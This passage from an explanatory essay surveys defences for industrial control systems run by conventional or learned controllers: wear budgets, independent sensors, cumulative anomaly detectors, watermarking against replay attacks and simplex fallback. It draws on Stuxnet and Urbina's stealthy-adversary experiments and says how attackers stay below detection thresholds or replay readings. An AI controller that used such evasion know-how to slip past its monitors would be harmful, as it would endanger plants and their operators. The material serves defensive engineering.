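Research on attacks often omits this step. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson, 2018) measures the harm of an attack by the probability that a critical state, such as a temperature or the flow through a power line, leaves its safety region, and calls the attack harmless if that probability is close to zero. By this measure, 40 crossings a day would be harmless if the turbine's output stayed within its limits. Adding damage to the list of critical states would correct this in principle, but the method assumes a linear plant that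 has settled into steady operation, and damage keeps growing.

A budget also depends on a good estimate of wear. If the part actually failed after 6,000 crossings, 2.7 a day would break it in about six years. The budget limits only the wear it counts, so a controller could hold a turbine inside the rough zone for hours to avoid crossings and remain within budget. The count also has to come from true readings. During Stuxnet's speed attack, a counter that took rotor speeds from the PLC's memory would have recorded no speed changes.

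The owner must also decide what happens when the budget of crossings runs out. Blocking further crossings could be dangerous, because a turbine running above the rough zone has to cross it to shut down. Raising an alarm or switching to a controller that crosses less often would be safer.

A wear budget works even if no one knows why the wear is happening. An intruder who knows the budget can use all of it, but the part will still last as long as the owner planned if the estimate is right and the counter gives the true count.

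### Independent protection and independent sensors

A protection system needs its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the machine. Stuxnet's two attacks let us compare what happens with and without such a system, because the pressure attack subverted the protection system while the speed attack left it working.

During the speed attack, the protection system could still isolate cracked rotors. According to Langner, it would have dumped the gas from the cascade if a whole stage had failed. The system could therefore limit how far the damage spread, but only after rotors had begun to fail.

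Protection systems also respond late to gradual wear. The turbine that failed at Sayano-Shushenskaya had no automatic trip on vibration. A trip might have stopped the turbine before its cover came loose, but it would not have prevented the fatigue cracks that had already formed in the cover's studs. Protection systems are best at preventing a worn part from causing a disaster.

Sensors that send readings to people or alarms without going through the controller can give an earlier warning, because whoever controls the controller's memory can't alter those readings. At Natanz, a pressure gauge with its own display would have shown the rise that the 21-second recording hid. A power meter or a microphone in the hall might have revealed the changes in rotor speed.

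Network traffic can also be an independent source. An infected monitoring computer queried the PLCs every five seconds for data outside their normal program. Langner thinks anyone who had analyzed this traffic closely would have realized within hours that something was wrong.

When a controller is misspecified, the ordinary sensor readings are already accurate, so an extra sensor helps only if it measures something the existing ones don't, such as strain in a bolt, and somebody acts on the reading.

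### Comparing readings with a model

Model-based anomaly detection uses a model to predict each reading from the commands and earlier readings, then examines the residual *r*, the gap between the prediction and the actual reading. For example, if a valve opens, the model should predict a rise in the tank's water level.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. A cumulative detector keeps a running total:

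S next = max(0, S now + r − δ)

Here *r* is the size of the gap, and engineers set *δ* a little above the normal average of *r* so that the total usually stays near zero. If *r* is 0.3 at every step and *δ* is 0.2, a simple detector with a threshold of 0.5 never raises an alarm, but a cumulative detector with a threshold of 1 raises one at the eleventh step.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) compared the two kinds of detector on a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage of the plant adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7. A pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes. Both detectors detected an attack that falsified the pH reading so that the acid pump kept running. Only the cumulative detector detected an attack that kept the pump running while reporting that it was off.

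Urbina and colleagues then assumed a much stronger adversary, who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. A detector never catches this adversary, so instead of the detection rate they measured how much harm the adversary could do in a given time, and compared that with how often the detector raised false alarms. The adversary needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 against their best model, and less than three against a simpler linear model. Given enough time, the adversary succeeded against every model, so the detector only delayed the harm, leaving time for something else to possibly reveal the problem.

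In another stage, the adversary tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The simple detector prevented a spill only when engineers set it so tightly that it raised many false alarms. The cumulative detector prevented a spill while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it means eight or nine false alarms a day from one tank. Operators at Sayano-Shushenskaya turned off alarms that kept sounding, and staff who get this many false alarms might do the same.

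The team also analyzed network traffic from a working water utility with more than 100 PLCs. A model of two closely related signals left the adversary less room to evade detection than separate models did, as long as the adversary controlled only one of them. This supports the idea that falsifying many sensors consistently is harder than falsifying one.

Urbina and colleagues considered one attack too risky to try on the real equipment. To tamper with the tank's pumps undetected, they would have had to switch them on and off rapidly, which would have damaged them. They measured harm to this tank by the error in its water level, so an attack that wore out the pumps while keeping the level nearly correct would have scored as almost harmless.

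When an adversary tampered with actuators in a simulated power grid, the effect depended heavily on the type of controller. A controller with an integral term, as in PID control, gradually corrected the disturbance and returned the grid to 60 hertz. A controller with only a proportional term let the adversary hold the frequency away from its target. The integral term gave no lasting benefit against false sensor readings. A learned policy may have nothing equivalent to an integral term, so an owner who replaces a conventional control loop with a learned policy could lose this protection without realizing it had existed.

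Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residuals at zero while driving the plant into an unsafe state. Stuxnet's pressure attack came close to that degree of control. Residuals are also little help in detecting a misspecified controller. A turbine that crosses the rough zone 40 times a day still responds to each command as the model predicts, so the detector finds no discrepancy.

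### Adding a known signal to expose a replay

A replay can defeat an ordinary residual detector because readings recorded during steady operation look like live ones. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* that, under some stability conditions, the detector eventually raises alarms no more often during a replay than in normal operation. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) describes some control systems in which the detector's prediction instead drifts further and further from the recording, which exposes any long replay.

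In 2009, a year before Stuxnet was discovered, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replays in the other systems. Sinopoli's talk abstract, *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, compares the attack to playing back old security video during a break-in. The method, called watermarking, adds a small random signal to the commands and checks that the readings respond to it.

Take a plant with one reading *y*, one command *u* and an added signal *s*:

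next reading = a·y + b·(u + s) + noise

The constants *a* and *b* describe how the plant behaves. The detector knows *s* and includes it in the prediction, so normally only noise remains in the residual. A recording contains the plant's response to an older signal, *s′*. If the controller reacts to the replayed readings as it did to the originals, the residual becomes

r = b·(s′ − s) + noise

If the noise has variance σ² and the signal has variance *U*, the average squared residual rises from σ² to σ² + 2b²U. The average squared residual therefore triples when the signal moves the reading about as much as the noise does.

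A stronger signal makes a replay easier to detect but disturbs the plant more. Sinopoli says an owner can reach a chosen probability of detection, without more false alarms, by accepting either slower detection or worse control. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) frames the choice as finding the signal that maximizes the probability of detection within a limit on lost performance.

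In *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022) tested physical watermarking on real equipment, a small water distribution network that supplies six consumer tanks. They considered an attack in which someone steals water and replays old readings to hide the loss. Small changes in the supply valves had no visible effect on flow, so the team overrode the ordinary controllers and moved the valves at random between 25 and 45 percent open. They chose this range so that consumers would still get enough water on average.

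When each check used 250 readings, Ahmed and colleagues detected every replay for five of the six consumers and about 71 percent for the sixth. With 10 readings, detection ranged from 53 to 88 percent. They did not test replays of readings recorded after the random signal began, which an attacker would usually have in a plant that always used such a signal.

The method can also wear valves out faster, because they move more often. Ahmed and colleagues expect this to be a minor problem with modern valves, some of which last for more than 200 million cycles. Few turbines could tolerate random changes in load so easily. The method is unsuitable for equipment that can only be on or off, such as the isolation valves at Natanz.

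*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) reduces the disturbance by using reinforcement learning to adjust the signal, keeping it weak in normal operation and strengthening it when the readings look suspicious. In tests on a real stepper motor, a simulated mechanical system and an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, the paper reports faster detection and less loss of performance than with fixed signals. This safeguard is itself a learned controller that moves machinery. Its reward covers control performance, energy use and detection, but not wear, though a cap limits the signal's strength.

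A check on whether readings respond to commands has to run outside any equipment an intruder might control. During the pressure attack, the intruder could have disabled a check running in the compromised PLC, but a check on a separate computer could have detected that the readings no longer responded to the commands.

The added signal tests only whether readings are live. A misspecified controller acts on true readings, and the plant responds to the signal as expected, so the check passes no matter how much wear the controller's commands cause.

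### Falling back to a simple controller

In a simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the plant most of the time while a simpler one stands by. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches an unsafe state. Engineers need to verify only the decision module and the simple controller, which makes the design attractive for a learned policy that nobody can fully check.

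In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) adapted this design after Stuxnet. They put the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip that the main computer could not reprogram, and connected the sensors and motor directly to that chip. The chip also timed the complex controller's program. Control programs usually do the same work at every step, so extra code tends to change how long each step takes.

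The researchers tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart has to keep upright. The control program took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds per step, and the chip allowed 4.6 to 5.7. To imitate an intrusion, they added a loop of extra arithmetic. Even the smallest loop pushed the run time outside the permitted range, which the chip could detect within 5.7 microseconds. The older design, which monitors only the physical state, took 100 milliseconds to respond when they applied full voltage to topple the rod.

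The timing check suits attacks like Stuxnet, which added code to a PLC, though Mohan and colleagues say that PLCs would probably need different measurements. The check would be much less useful against a tampered policy. If an intruder changes only the numbers inside a neural network, the computer performs the same calculations on different values, so the timing may stay the same.

The decision module would then have to detect the danger from the state of the plant. Mohan and colleagues admit that the module can protect only against conditions that engineers identified beforehand. They write that if it did not monitor motor speed, Stuxnet's commands for alternating high and low speeds would still reach the motors. This qualifies the paper's broader claim that the physical system stays safe even when an intruder has full control of the main computer.

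Gradual wear is such a condition. A module that monitors only the turbine's current output would allow all 40 daily crossings, but one that also tracked accumulated wear could switch to the simple controller when wear reached a set limit. That controller would then have to be gentle on the turbine as well as reliable, and the conventional controller at Sayano-Shushenskaya was not gentle.

If the learned controller resumes as soon as the plant recovers, the two controllers may keep alternating, and the switching could add wear. Requiring a person to turn the learned controller back on, as in the chiller trials, makes this less likely.

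### What official guidance asks of owners

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries issued voluntary guidance on AI in industrial plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) first asks owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs. If they do choose AI, it recommends several of the safeguards above:

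- **Human involvement.** Owners should limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- **Limits and monitoring.** They should define safe operating bounds, log what goes into and comes out of the AI system, and watch for drift in its behavior.
- **Independent checks.** They should train staff to compare its output with other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses.
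- **Fallback.** They should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and plan how to bypass or replace the AI system if it fails.

The guidance also recommends testing the AI system away from the working plant first, using real hardware as the system matures. It advises owners to send data out of the control network without giving the AI system standing access to that network. It is firmer about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions."

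Some deployed controllers, such as those at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki, differ from this advice by acting without approval for each command. The guidance does not forbid that. Approving every command would be slow and would do little to prevent wear when each command looks harmless by itself.

The guidance does not discuss a controller that gradually wears out equipment while working as designed. Its main worked example presents AI as a remedy for wear, using a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead to try to cut downtime by a quarter. It mentions equipment damage as a possible result of false information reaching decision-makers. An owner could include a limit on cumulative wear in the "safe operating bounds", but one who limited only pressure and speed at any given moment could reasonably claim to have followed the advice.

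CISA and its partners noted that international AI standards then focused mostly on ordinary computer systems rather than industrial plants. They referred owners to documents from the European standards body ETSI on AI cybersecurity and data supply chains. Those subjects are more relevant to tampering than to a controller whose objective leaves out equipment wear.

### The safeguards applied to four cases

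Most safeguards do not distinguish a tampered policy that acts on true readings from a misspecified one. But an intruder can choose a moment when the machine is vulnerable and may know which thresholds to stay below. The entries in this table are inferred from how each safeguard works, not from tests.

| Safeguard | Stuxnet's pressure attack | Stuxnet's speed attack | Objective that omits wear | Tampered policy |
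|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Would need a separately enforced cap on closed valves | Could block overspeed if the code can't change the limit | Allow wear inside the limits | Restrict sudden harm, but allow wear inside the limits |
| Wear budget | Would need true pressure readings | Could count speed changes with a separate sensor | Flags the kinds of wear it counts | Flags the kinds of wear it counts |
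| Independent protection system | Subverted by the attack | Still worked, but isolated rotors only after they failed | Responds late, to symptoms such as vibration | May stop sudden harm; responds late to wear |
| Sensors that bypass the controller | Could show the real pressure | Could show the real speed | Help if they measure wear or its symptoms | Help if they measure wear or its symptoms |
| Model-based anomaly detection | Likely to miss the replay | Might notice a mismatch between stale speeds and other readings | Misses it | Misses it if readings are true |
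| Known added signal | Could expose the replay, but unsuitable for on-off valves | Could expose stale speeds if checked elsewhere | Misses it | Misses it if readings are true |
| Fallback to a simple controller | Would need its own pressure sensors and control of the valves | Works if it monitors speed and controls the drives | Works only if it tracks damage | Prevents known unsafe states; limits wear only if it tracks damage |
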